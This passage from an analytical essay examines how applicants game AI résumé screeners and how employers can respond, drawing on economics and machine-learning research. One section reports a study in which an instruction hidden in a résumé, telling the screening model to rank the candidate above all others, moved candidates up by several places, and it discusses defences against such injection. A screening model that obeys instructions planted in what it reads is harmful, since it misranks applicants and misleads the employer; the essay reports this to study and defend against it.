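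The same trap appears in the calculation when everyone's tool adds 2 points. The employer knows about the tools, and the correlation is still 0.71. But if an applicant who would have ranked at the 99th percentile refuses to use a tool, her score is 2 points lower than it would have been, which drops her to about the 82nd percentile, well below the cutoff for a 1% shortlist. So she uses the tool too, and nobody gains. Unlike the extra effort of Holmström's workers, polishing a résumé produces nothing the employer can use.

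An arms race of this kind wastes applicants' time and money, but selection remains informative. This is the best case for an employer when every applicant games the score, and it occurs only if they game by similar amounts, because the employer can then correct for the gaming.

### Unequal gaming ability

If applicants differ in how much they game, the employer can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from every score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem with people who differ in two hidden ways. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability determines how easily they can go beyond it. The observer sees only the resulting action, so a high score may come from a strong applicant or a skilled gamer. In Spence's example, people differ in only one way, and the employer can sort them perfectly.

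Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a simple version:

*x* = η + *m*βγ

The observed action *x* is the natural action η plus gaming. The amount of gaming depends on the person's gaming ability (γ), how easy the action is to manipulate (*m*), and how strongly the decision depends on the action (β). The spread of gaming was fixed in the earlier calculation, but here it grows with the employer's reliance on the score. If γ varies as much as η and is unrelated to it, the correlation between *x* and η is 0.71 when *m*β is 1, and doubling β lowers it to 0.45. As the stakes rise, differences in the observed action increasingly reflect gaming ability rather than natural action.

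In this model, chatbots make résumés easier to manipulate, which raises *m*, but they may also make people more equal in gaming ability, γ, because anyone can now produce what used to take a paid résumé writer. In slides for the same paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) summarize a system's susceptibility to manipulation as *m* times the spread of γ, divided by the spread of η. A tool that doubled *m* and halved the spread of γ would therefore leave informativeness unchanged.

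But the equalising effect probably has a limit. In the slides, gaming ability includes willingness to cheat, along with skill and how much a person stands to gain. Better tools can close the gap in skill, but they don't make Dana, who deletes the certificate she never earned, as willing to cheat as an applicant who leaves it in. This difference in willingness matters more as invented claims become more convincing.

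*Muddled Information* also finds that showing a person's action to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones, because the person has more to gain from manipulating it. In hiring, this suggests that a scoring product used by 500 employers would attract more gaming than one used by a single firm, and that each new customer could make the scores slightly less informative for the rest.

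The theory does not determine whether strong or weak people are better at gaming the score. The slides describe a positive link between gaming ability and the valued trait as perhaps the more natural case, but a negative one as "not unreasonable". If the link is negative and the weight on the score is heavy enough, a higher score indicates a weaker person, as it also does when *b* is below −1.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found a case in which higher stakes made a score more informative. Brazil's ENEM exam was originally used to measure schools, so pupils had little personal reason to prepare for it. Federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, which let the researchers compare similar pupils who took the same exam with high or low stakes.

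When the stakes rose, the gap in scores between private and public school pupils widened by about 10%, with the largest gains at private schools that focused on exam preparation, as critics of such exams would expect. But the scores also became better predictors of whether pupils stayed in college and graduated. Most correlations rose by roughly 10% to 30%, though the absolute increases were small (about 0.03 for completing a degree). Part of the improvement came from scores tracking family background more closely, since background also helps people finish college. The results for wages were inconclusive.

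So the positive case does occur, but it seems a poor guide to AI-written résumés. Private school pupils improved across nearly all the mathematical skills in the exam, and they tended to gain most in the skills that best predicted staying in college. Preparing for a mathematics exam involves doing mathematics, but an applicant needs no payroll skill to have a chatbot rewrite "office duties" as "payroll", and a weak applicant can do it as easily as a strong one.

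### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart first stated his law in 1975, writing that statistical regularities "tend to collapse" when people rely on them for control. The calculation shows that this doesn't always happen, since the correlation stays the same when all applicants game the score equally. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the collapse, which have different causes in hiring.

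Regressional failure happens even without gaming, because choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest applicants. In the calculation without gaming, the top 1% have an average score of 3.8 but an average ability of 1.9, and the other half of the score is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest variant to overcome because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it. An employer here would expect each applicant's ability to be half their score. It would be less disappointed, but it would still hire the same people, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

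Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between a score and what it is meant to predict no longer holds. Among ordinary résumés, a closer match to the posting tends to go with more relevant experience. But a résumé that matches almost word for word is probably a copy of the posting. An employer that learned the relationship from ordinary résumés and then picks the closest match out of 10,000 may pick the copy.

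In causal failure, the employer itself breaks the link. Suppose a company notices that its best clerks had clearly organised résumés, so it publishes a template with the headings its software reads most easily. Applicants all fill in the template as instructed and their scores go up, but clear organisation no longer distinguishes anyone.

Adversarial failure comes from people with goals of their own, such as an applicant who lists a payroll certificate she doesn't have because it raises her score. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this kind of failure to a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the reward. They also note that adversaries can cause failure through the other mechanisms. A tool that rewrites a résumé until it matches the posting almost perfectly pushes it into the range where extremal failure occurs, and an employer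 that had never received such a résumé would have no data on what its score means.

An employer's options depend on the type of failure. Better measurement reduces regressional failure. Causal failure results from the employer's own actions, so the employer can stop it once it notices. Adversarial failure is harder to fix because applicants will react to the fix.

### A test with ten résumés

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested what happens as more applicants use the same trick. They gave two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, a posting for an IT support job and ten made-up résumés to rank from best to worst. They inserted one of two sentences into some of the résumés, without adding any qualifications. One was the boast "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate." The other was an instruction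 to rate the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained.

In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In a mixed pool, five candidates had ten years and the other five had five years. The table gives the average number of places a candidate gained when nobody else in the pool used the trick.

| Screener | Inserted text | Equal pool | Mixed pool, more experienced candidate | Mixed pool, less experienced candidate |
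|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Boast | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Boast | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The boast barely affected GPT-4o-mini's rankings but strongly affected DeepSeek-V3.2's. In a pool of ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a single boast produced most of that gain.

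Baxi and colleagues write that injection occasionally lets weaker candidates outrank stronger ones, but "occasionally" is too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the order. Even if the model had originally put all five less experienced candidates at the bottom, their average starting place would have been eighth. A gain of 6.5 places means that the candidate who used the trick finished, on average, between first and second. More experienced candidates gained less mainly because they started near the top.

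The gains shrank as more candidates used the trick, and in the pool of equals they approached zero once about 80% did. This fits the calculation, in which a boost that everyone gets changes nothing. But much of the decline would occur even if the models stayed just as easy to manipulate, because ten candidates share ten places. If the trick put every user above every non-user, the average gain would be 4.5 places for one user, one place for eight users, and zero for ten.

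The mixed pool gives better evidence that the screeners still considered experience. When only the less experienced candidates boasted, all five could in principle have taken the top five places, for an average gain of five places. Instead, their gains fell rapidly toward zero as more of them boasted. The order's effect also declined, but it remained more effective than the boast.

The study is narrow, with one job posting, pools of ten candidates, and two models that are less capable than today's best. It measured quality by years of experience, and the posting asked for only five, so even the weaker candidates were qualified. The inserted sentences were short and fixed, whereas a real applicant could refine the wording. No recruiter read the results, so a candidate who ranked first with an absurd instruction in her résumé faced no consequences.

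The trick is also rare in real applicant pools, and it helps an applicant most when few others use it. About one in 1,400 of the hireEZ résumés contained an instruction to the software. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred pools of ten applicants would include such a résumé. The few applicants who try it on a weak screener could gain a lot, but most shortlists would be unaffected.

Baxi and colleagues did not test the case closest to the thought experiment, in which strong and weak candidates all use the trick at once. In the pool where everyone used it, the candidates were equally experienced, so there was no correct ranking for the model to recover. In the mixed pool, only one experience group used it at a time. The calculation predicts that the more experienced candidates would return to the top if the trick gave everyone the same boost. But the boost might not be equal. When only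 one group used the trick, it helped less experienced candidates much more than experienced ones, and part of that difference could remain when everyone uses it.

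## How a screener can respond

An employer that expects applicants to game its score can plan for this when it sets the scoring rule. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after the 2015 paper *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. The paper opens with the example of a school that finds pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

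The model is a one-round game. The employer publishes a rule for accepting applications. Each applicant then changes their application only if the gain from acceptance is larger than the effort and expense of changing it. The employer wants its decisions to be right about what applicants were like before they changed anything. Because it moves first, it can work out the applicants' best response to every possible rule and choose the rule that will do best after they have responded.

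Finding that rule can be easy or practically impossible, depending on how the effort of gaming varies between applications. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each version of an application takes a set amount of effort to produce. Without such restrictions on effort, they prove that no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule, unless a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider hard turns out to be easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar proof for finding a rule that is only locally optimal. A rough plan can still help. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumptions about their effort were somewhat wrong.

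### Raising the bar

The simplest plan is to demand a higher score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which scores run from 1 to 100 and an applicant is qualified if their true score is at least 50. Each extra point uses up a third of what acceptance is worth to the applicant. Gaining two points is worthwhile if it gets them in, but gaining three would use up the whole benefit.

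With the bar at 50, unqualified applicants with true scores of 48 and 49 game their way in. With the bar at 52, gaming isn't worth it for them, but it is for qualified applicants at 50 and 51. The table shows the results with one applicant at each score. The last column gives the total effort qualified applicants would need to reach the bar, where 1 is the value of one acceptance.

| Bar | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants rejected | Cost for the qualified to reach the bar |
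|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 53 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A bar of 52 gives the employer perfect accuracy only if every qualified applicant near the bar games. If Dana's true score is 51 and she sends her résumé as it is, she fails. Because the bar has gone up by exactly the amount that people can game, some of the people the employer wants now have to game to pass.

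In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average effort and expense qualified people need to get accepted. They prove, for a broad class of ways to measure that effort and expense, that an institution that ignores gaming when it sets its bar can become more accurate only by raising this burden. Of the bars worth considering, the most accurate one puts the largest burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions should often choose a bar between these two, such as 51 in the example.

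The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some applicants have worse tools, so that raising their score by one point takes effort worth two-thirds of an acceptance instead of one-third. With the bar at 52, a qualified applicant in this group with a true score of 51 needs twice as much effort as someone with the same score and better tools. For one with a true score of 50, reaching the bar would take more effort than acceptance is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that this kind of gap widens as the institution improves its accuracy, and they illustrate it with American credit scores.

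Chatbots make this worse because they let people gain many more points for the same effort or money. If a tool made it worthwhile to gain 20 points, the bar would have to be 70, and qualified applicants between 50 and 69 would fail unless they used the tool. If it made gaining more than 50 points worthwhile, no bar on a 100-point scale would keep out every unqualified applicant.

No bar works perfectly when only some applicants game, which is the realistic case if about half use AI tools. A bar of 50 lets in gamers whose true scores are 48 and 49. Raising it to 52 keeps them out but also rejects honest applicants who score 50 and 51.

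### Giving the score less weight

An employer can also give the score less weight, which reduces gaming in Frankel and Kartik's model. In that model, the employer multiplies the score by this weight to predict each applicant's natural action, the one they would take without gaming.

The table uses their numerical example, in which gaming ability varies as much as the natural action and is unrelated to it. Error is the average squared mistake in the prediction. An employer that ignored the score and treated everyone as average would have an error of 1. The calculation assumes that the employer subtracts the average amount of gaming.

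| How the employer sets the weight | Weight | Correlation of score with natural action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Plans for gaming | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The employer in the top row does no better than one that ignores the score. Refitting the weight on new data fixes most of the problem, but the best weight is lower still. A weight of 0.68 already fits the data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. But the lower weight gives applicants less reason to game the score, which makes it more informative straight away.

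The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once the employer uses 0.59 and applicants game less, the new data would support a weight of about 0.74. An analyst who didn't know why the weight was low would think it was a mistake and raise it, and the gaming would return. A software vendor might be better at keeping the weight low, because it could fix the weights itself and show employers only the total. Frankel and Kartik mention work by the economist Ian Ball on an intermediary of this kind.

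Competition also tempts a firm to use its data fully. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a market with many firms, a firm that deliberately underuses its data only puts itself at a disadvantage. Dana may send much the same résumé to 40 companies, so she won't polish it less because one of them gives it less weight.

Two other limits matter in hiring. Multiplying every score by 0.59 doesn't change the ranking, so it helps an employer that shortlists the top 100 only if there is other evidence to weigh more heavily, such as a work test. The best weight also falls toward zero as gaming gets easier. If applicants in the example responded five times as strongly, the best weight would be about 0.25, and the error would be 0.66 even with perfect planning. The advice would then be close to ignoring résumé scores, which may be correct but gives an employer with 10,000 résumés little help in screening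 them.

### Adding noise

Accepting some applicants at random can also remove the incentive to game the score. In the 100-point example, suppose the employer accepts everyone at 51 or above, two-thirds of applicants at 50, one-third at 49, and nobody below that. Each extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is only enough to offset the effort of gaining it, so nobody benefits from gaming.

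This rule sometimes accepts the unqualified applicant at 49 and rejects the qualified one at 50. It averages two-thirds of a mistake per pool, while the bar of 52 makes none. But under that bar, qualified applicants waste a total of 1 unit of effort. Braverman and Garg judge rules by accuracy minus wasted effort, and by that measure the random rule is better. They prove that when the effort of gaming takes a simple form, the most efficient random rule always leaves applicants with no reason to game. An employer that cares only about accuracy would still choose 52 here, though in other examples randomness improves accuracy too.

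The approach works badly when gaming takes little effort. If the effort of gaining one point equaled a thirtieth of the value of being accepted, the chance of acceptance could rise by only a thirtieth per point, so the employer would have to spread the lottery over about 30 of the 100 possible scores. If gaming took no effort, only a lottery with the same odds for everyone would deter it.

Braverman and Garg also identify practical obstacles to using a lottery. The law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes. Once applicants stop gaming their scores, the employer does best to drop the lottery and accept everyone who scores at least 50, which brings the gaming back. With many employers, an applicant's overall chance depends on how many of them use lotteries, so they would have to coordinate.

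Braverman and Garg suggest that making the measurement noisier may be easier to stick to, for example by restricting the information the decision-maker receives. An employer can't go back on this as easily, because it never has the precise scores. Noise makes a score less informative, so it helps only if it deters enough gaming to make up for that. Braverman and Garg construct cases where it does, and where it also evens out the error rates of groups with different gaming costs. Their proofs show only that such cases exist, and they cover a single measured feature, so an employer can't use them to decide how much noise to add to a résumé score.

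### Rewriting every résumé

An employer could give all applicants the same AI help instead of discouraging them from using it. The two-ticket scheme in *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) is based on this idea. The researchers first measured how rewriting changes scores, using 520 real technology résumés, half from project managers and half from user interface designers. Language models rewrote each résumé with instructions to improve it without adding facts, and an open-source program scored the results by how closely their wording matched a job posting.

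Rewriting with GPT-4o raised the scores of 75% of the résumés, while Mixtral-8x7B, a cheaper model, raised only half. Some scores fell after rewriting. For one project-manager posting, the stronger models raised designers' résumés to at least the level of project managers' original ones. For a design posting, they mostly helped the designers, probably because the job requires distinctive skills that the project managers' résumés didn't mention.

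Rewriting a résumé a second time with the same model changed little, because the first pass had already put the language and layout into a conventional form. An employer can therefore rewrite the résumés it receives, which will help applicants who haven't used a good tool much more than those who have.

In the scheme, the employer runs every submitted résumé through its own model, scores both versions, and keeps the higher score. It doesn't need to know who used AI. Suppose Dana and another applicant have the same qualifications, and neither original résumé would pass. His expensive tool gives him a 60% chance of passing, and her free one gives her 20%. If the employer's rewrite has a 50% chance of passing, each applicant is rejected only if both versions fail, so his chance of rejection is 20% (0.4 × 0.5) and hers is 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Both are now more likely to pass, and the gap between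 them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

The scheme makes gaming more equal, and by the earlier calculation, equal gaming does not harm the ranking. Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme by giving half the applicants GPT-4o, which the employer also used, and the other half a weaker tool or none. Applicants submitted whichever version scored higher. The employer set its bar so that almost no one from the wrong occupation would pass.

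| Job | Weaker group's tool | Qualified accepted, usual method | Qualified accepted, two tickets | Gap between groups, usual method | Gap between groups, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
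| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | 1 point |

The scheme helps most when the weaker group has no AI. When that group has GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, there is hardly any gap to close. The scheme is therefore less valuable now that decent chatbots are free, although a new generation of expensive tools could reopen the gap.

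The scheme also doesn't turn a poor screener into a good one. Even with two tickets, at least 86% of qualified project managers were rejected. Overall accuracy improved in all six comparisons but never exceeded 69%, where guessing would get 50%. The screening task was also easy, because applicants only needed the right occupation to count as qualified. Telling a good payroll clerk from a mediocre one is harder than telling a designer from a project manager.

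Cohen and colleagues extend the scheme to *n* tickets by having the employer repeatedly rewrite the best version so far. Suppose each rewrite gives a résumé a chance *p* of passing. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows unless *p* is zero. In the limit, the outcome depends only on the applicant's original résumé and the employer's model, not on the applicant's own tool. The remaining gap between groups shrinks exponentially with *n*.

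This proves that the outcome becomes equal, but not that it becomes correct. With enough tickets, an unqualified applicant with even a small chance of passing will also pass. The accuracy guarantee therefore assumes that the bar already keeps out every unqualified applicant, however their résumés are rewritten, and that the employer can add tickets without moving it.

Cohen and colleagues can guarantee an unchanged bar if the employer's model is no better than the best tool that applicants have, but the *n*-ticket result requires the model to be at least as good as that tool. Both conditions hold only if the two are equally good. The first condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiment the bar moved only slightly, from 84.3 to 86.1 in one version, so the conflict between the conditions may matter more to the proof than in practice.

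A more serious problem is that the model assumes rewriting changes only style, not facts. Cohen and colleagues told their models not to add facts and found none added in the samples they checked, but Pappalardo's models often added unsupported material. An invented certificate would still help an applicant after any number of rewrites that preserved the facts. And if the employer's own model invented a certificate, the employer would be crediting an applicant with a qualification they had never claimed.

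The measured stagnation also casts doubt on the *n*-ticket result's assumption that each rewrite is a fresh chance. If the tenth rewrite is nearly identical to the ninth, it probably adds very little. One extra rewrite seems worth trying for an employer committed to scoring résumés by similarity, but the case for many rewrites is mostly theoretical.

### Blocking hidden manipulation

An employer can also try to detect and neutralise manipulation. This is reasonable for hidden text, which has no honest purpose. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two defences using job postings and professional profiles from LinkedIn: a warning in the screener's instructions, and extra training that taught the model to recognise instructions that didn't belong to its task.

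Without a defence, manipulation improved a candidate's rating about 42% of the time. The table shows how much each defence lowered that rate and how it affected candidates who hadn't manipulated anything.

| Defence | Fall in successful manipulation | Honest candidates accepted | Rise in false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | |
| Warning | 10.1 points | 33.7% | 12.5 points |
| Extra training | 15.4 points | 35.9% | 10.4 points |
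| Both | 26.3 points | 26.8% | 19.4 points |

The combined defence stopped well over half of the manipulation that had worked, but it also rejected about four in ten of the honest candidates who would otherwise have been accepted. Whether it is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. If 1% of 10,000 applicants hide text, as in the hireEZ résumés, the combined defence would stop about 26 successful manipulations and falsely reject about 1,900 honest applicants, which is more than 70 for every manipulation stopped.

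The real harm to honest candidates could be smaller. Mu and colleagues counted a false rejection when the defended model turned down an honest candidate whom the undefended model had accepted. If the defence simply made the screener stricter with everyone, an employer could lower the threshold for acceptance and recover most of those candidates. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix a change in how the screener ranked candidates. The acceptance figures don't show which of these happened.

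Searching each file for hidden text before the screener reads it looks like a better option. At the false-alarm rate Zhang and colleagues found, a search of 10,000 résumés would wrongly flag about 15, and a recruiter could check all the flagged files by hand in an afternoon.

### Rejecting people who sound like AI

Filtering out AI-written text is much harder to justify. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the words, but the employer needs to know whether they are true. An employer using one would reject Dana, whose chatbot correctly described her six years of payroll work, and pass an applicant who made up his experience and wrote the text himself. If half of applicants use AI to write their applications, the filter would also discard half the pool.

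In practice, detection is also fallible, whether by software or by a recruiter's instinct. In 2026, Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries (Employment Practices Solutions, *Is That Applicant Real?*, 2026). Of the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, 89% believed that they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, 2026).

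The 89% is the share of employers who think they have made this mistake at least once, not the rate at which they make it. An employer that wrongly rejected just 0.22% of honest applicants would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 honest applications. Respondents also had little way of checking whether the people they rejected were real. The headline of Cawley (2026), *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, says that recruiters "admit" turning real candidates away, which is a stronger claim than that they believe they have. Greenhouse sells AI interviews, and its chief executive offered them as the solution to the problem the survey described.

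Still, the belief probably has some basis. The survey question combined two very different reasons to reject someone, "seemed fake" and "seemed AI-generated." A recruiter who treats polished prose as a warning sign will reject some people who simply write well and many who used a chatbot honestly.

Cawley (2026) reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that some jobseekers are already rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. These applicants are now optimising their CVs to sound human, which a chatbot can also help them do.

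## What happens when both sides keep adapting

Applicants who rewrite their CVs to sound human are reacting to employers who reject text that sounds like AI, and employers will presumably react in turn. In the thought experiment, this continues indefinitely. The screener's rule could settle down, swing back and forth, or keep moving in one direction until employers can learn nothing from the score. A model with a single feature is enough to show what determines the outcome.

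### One feature, refitted every year

Suppose a screener predicts each applicant's ability from one feature, *x*, such as how closely the résumé matches the posting. The prediction is *w* × *x*, where the weight *w* is how heavily the screener relies on the feature. As in the earlier correlation example, the feature is the sum of ability, noise and gaming, and ability and noise each have a variance of 1:

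*x* = *q* + *e* + *g*

This time applicants choose how much to game. Each extra point on the feature raises their predicted ability by *w*, so *g* points of gaming bring a benefit of *wg*. The effort costs them *g*² / 2*k*, where *k* is how easily that person can game. Because of the square, each point takes more effort than the one before, as the easy edits run out. The applicant picks the *g* that maximises

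*wg* − *g*² / 2*k*

One more point of gaming adds *w* to the benefit and *g*/*k* to the cost. The applicant stops when these two amounts are equal, at *g* = *kw*. Frankel and Kartik's model has the same pattern of gaming.

In this example, ease of gaming is unrelated to ability, and its variance across applicants is *V*. The employer knows the average amount of gaming and subtracts it. The remaining gaming has a variance of *Vw*², so the feature's total variance is 2 + *Vw*².

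At the end of the year the employer learns how able the applicants were and refits the weight. The best-fitting weight is the covariance of the feature with ability, which is 1, divided by the variance of the feature:

new *w* = 1 / (2 + *Vw*²)

The table starts from a screener trained before anyone gamed.

| Refit | *V* = 0 | *V* = 4 | *V* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
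| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.409 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.460 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.456 and 0.044 in turn |

At *V* = 4, the first refit lowers the weight too far, because its data come from people who gamed the feature when its weight was 0.5. The lower weight gives applicants less reason to game, so the next year's data are less distorted by gaming and the weight goes back up. Each correction is less than half the size of the last, and the weight settles near 0.385. The correlation between the feature and ability ends up at 0.62, compared with 0.71 when nobody games.

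So the score keeps most of its information, and the employer's lower weight on it limits the damage even when gaming is very uneven. *V* would have to be about 980,000 for the correlation at the settling point to fall to 0.1. If the employer kept the weight at 0.5 with the same applicants, the correlation would be 0.002.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study an employer who can see some qualities directly, such as work history, and has to infer the rest from material that applicants can inflate. They prove that as applicants differ more in how easily they can game this material, its benefit shrinks toward zero under any scoring rule, including rules with lotteries. Once these differences are large, doubling them roughly halves what the material adds, after counting the effort applicants put into it. The proof assumes that applicants can't fake their work history,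 which is optimistic given that chatbots add unsupported claims to it.

### Why the weight starts to swing

At *V* = 100, the weight never settles. In a year when it is 0.456, applicants game heavily and the feature's correlation with ability is only 0.21, so the employer cuts the weight to 0.044. The next year almost nobody games and the correlation rises to 0.68, but the screener hardly uses the feature. Seeing the higher correlation, the employer raises the weight back to 0.456. If the feature is the match between résumé and posting, Dana's chances depend on whether she applies in an odd or an even year.

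The employer would do better to ignore the feature and treat every applicant as average, which would give an average squared error of 1 every year. Using the feature gives an error of 4.8 in the heavy-gaming years and 0.9 in the others.

The boundary between settling and swinging can be worked out exactly. If the weight alternates between *a* and *b*, each has to produce the other:

*a* = 1 / (2 + *Vb*²) and *b* = 1 / (2 + *Va*²)

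Solving these gives *a* + *b* = 1/2 and *ab* = 2/*V*. Two different numbers that add up to 1/2 have a product below 1/16. An alternating pair therefore exists only if *V* is above 32, and the weight settles when *V* is below 32.

At *V* = 32, gaming in response to a weight of 0.5 would vary nearly three times as much as ability does. That is a lot for one employer's use of one feature, so the weight would probably settle if a single employer refitted once a year. The weight also can't grow without limit in this model, because the formula always gives a number between 0 and 0.5.

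### The general condition for retraining to settle

The example is a small case of performative prediction, in which predictions change the data they are later judged on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework and defines a model as performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would return the same model. The weight of 0.385 is stable in this sense.

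Their condition for reaching a stable model uses three quantities. The first, ε, is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The curvature, *C*, is how steeply the model's error grows as it moves away from its best fit, so a high *C* means that the data pin the model down firmly. The smoothness constant, *S*, limits how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the fit. Retraining always converges if

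ε < *C* / *S*

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε*S*/*C*. A change in the rule leads applicants to adapt, their adaptation changes the next rule, and the changes die out if this second change to the rule is smaller than the first.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the condition can't be relaxed in general, because for any ε at or above *C*/*S* there is some case in which retraining never converges. In their simplest example, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts at least one half and always 1 if it predicts less. With retraining, the model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because no prediction is right once people have reacted to it.

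Retraining that fails in the worst case can still settle in typical cases. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation using the credit records of 18,357 people, in which borrowers could manipulate three of ten features, with the same linear benefit and quadratic cost as in the worked example. Retraining settled within a few rounds when manipulation was hard and oscillated when it was easy. Updating the model one small step at a time also settled at low levels of manipulation, even though none of the levels they tried met that method's theoretical condition for settling.

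A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one. In the worked example at *V* = 4, the employer would do slightly better by holding the weight at 0.34 than by letting it settle at 0.385, for the reason given earlier about committing to a low weight. The error would fall only from 0.615 to 0.605, and Frankel and Kartik point out that competition between employers would tend to erase this gain.

Newer work gives more reason for optimism about strong feedback. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers outcomes that depend partly on something real and partly on the model's own prediction. For example, how much a video is watched depends on its quality, but also on whether the platform promotes it because it expects people to watch. He proves that retraining, with a suitable penalty on large predictions, ends up ranking items by the real component, however weak it is. This holds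 even if 90% of the outcome comes from the prediction and only 10% from quality.

Something similar happens at work when managers give the best assignments to new hires with high scores, who then perform well partly for that reason. Hardt's theorem suggests that retraining could eventually correct this distortion, but it may take a long time. With a 90/10 split and no penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining distortion, so removing nine-tenths of the original distortion takes 22 rounds, or 22 years if the employer retrains annually.

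The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of gaming in the worked example. In Hardt's model, the same features always indicate the same underlying quality, whatever else changes. But once applicants game a résumé match, a 90% match no longer indicates the ability it used to.

### Cycles in adversarial networks

The thought experiment borrows its design from the generative adversarial network, which can also cycle without reaching a solution. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) reduces the problem to a toy case in which all the real data sit at one point, the generator controls a single number and the discriminator controls a single slope. When both networks updated at the same time, they moved further from the solution at every step, however small the steps were. When they took turns, they circled the solution in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging.

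The swings in the worked example have a different cause. Each year the employer moves all the way to the weight that fits last year's data, which overshoots. If it moved only halfway to that weight each year, the weight would settle near 0.185 even at *V* = 100. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) found a related pattern among several decision-makers predicting the same outcome. Cautious updates led to stability, while aggressive ones could lead to chaos in the mathematical sense, where tiny differences at the start produce completely different paths. With one feature and one employer, the worked example can't become chaotic, but a real screener uses many features and operates alongside many other screeners.

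A penalty on extreme settings helps in both cases. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (2020) trained simple networks on 50,000 small photographs and penalised both sides for large parameter values. As the penalty grew, the cycle shrank, and above a critical penalty it collapsed to a point. In the worked example, an employer could add *w*² to the error it minimises when refitting, which changes the formula to 1 / (3 + *Vw*²). The boundary then moves from *V* = 32 to *V* = 108, so at *V* = 100 the weight settles, at about 0.17. The error there is 0.80, slightly lower than at the settling point without the penalty.

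The effort of gaming is already a penalty of this kind for applicants, and chatbots reduce it. On this reading, cheap and capable writing tools make the hiring loop more likely to swing instead of settling, at least if they also widen the gap between applicants who game easily and those who don't. If the tools make everyone equally good at gaming, *V* falls and the loop becomes more stable.

Cycles are also less likely when each side has to cope with old opponents as well as the latest one. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. Each round evolved a program to beat all the earlier ones, and the result resembled convergent evolution, as when insects and mammals separately evolved eyes. An employer can do something similar by training its hiring algorithm on several years of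 applications. Pooling the last two years' data is enough to stop the swings at *V* = 100, though the weight takes many years to settle.

### Who adapts faster

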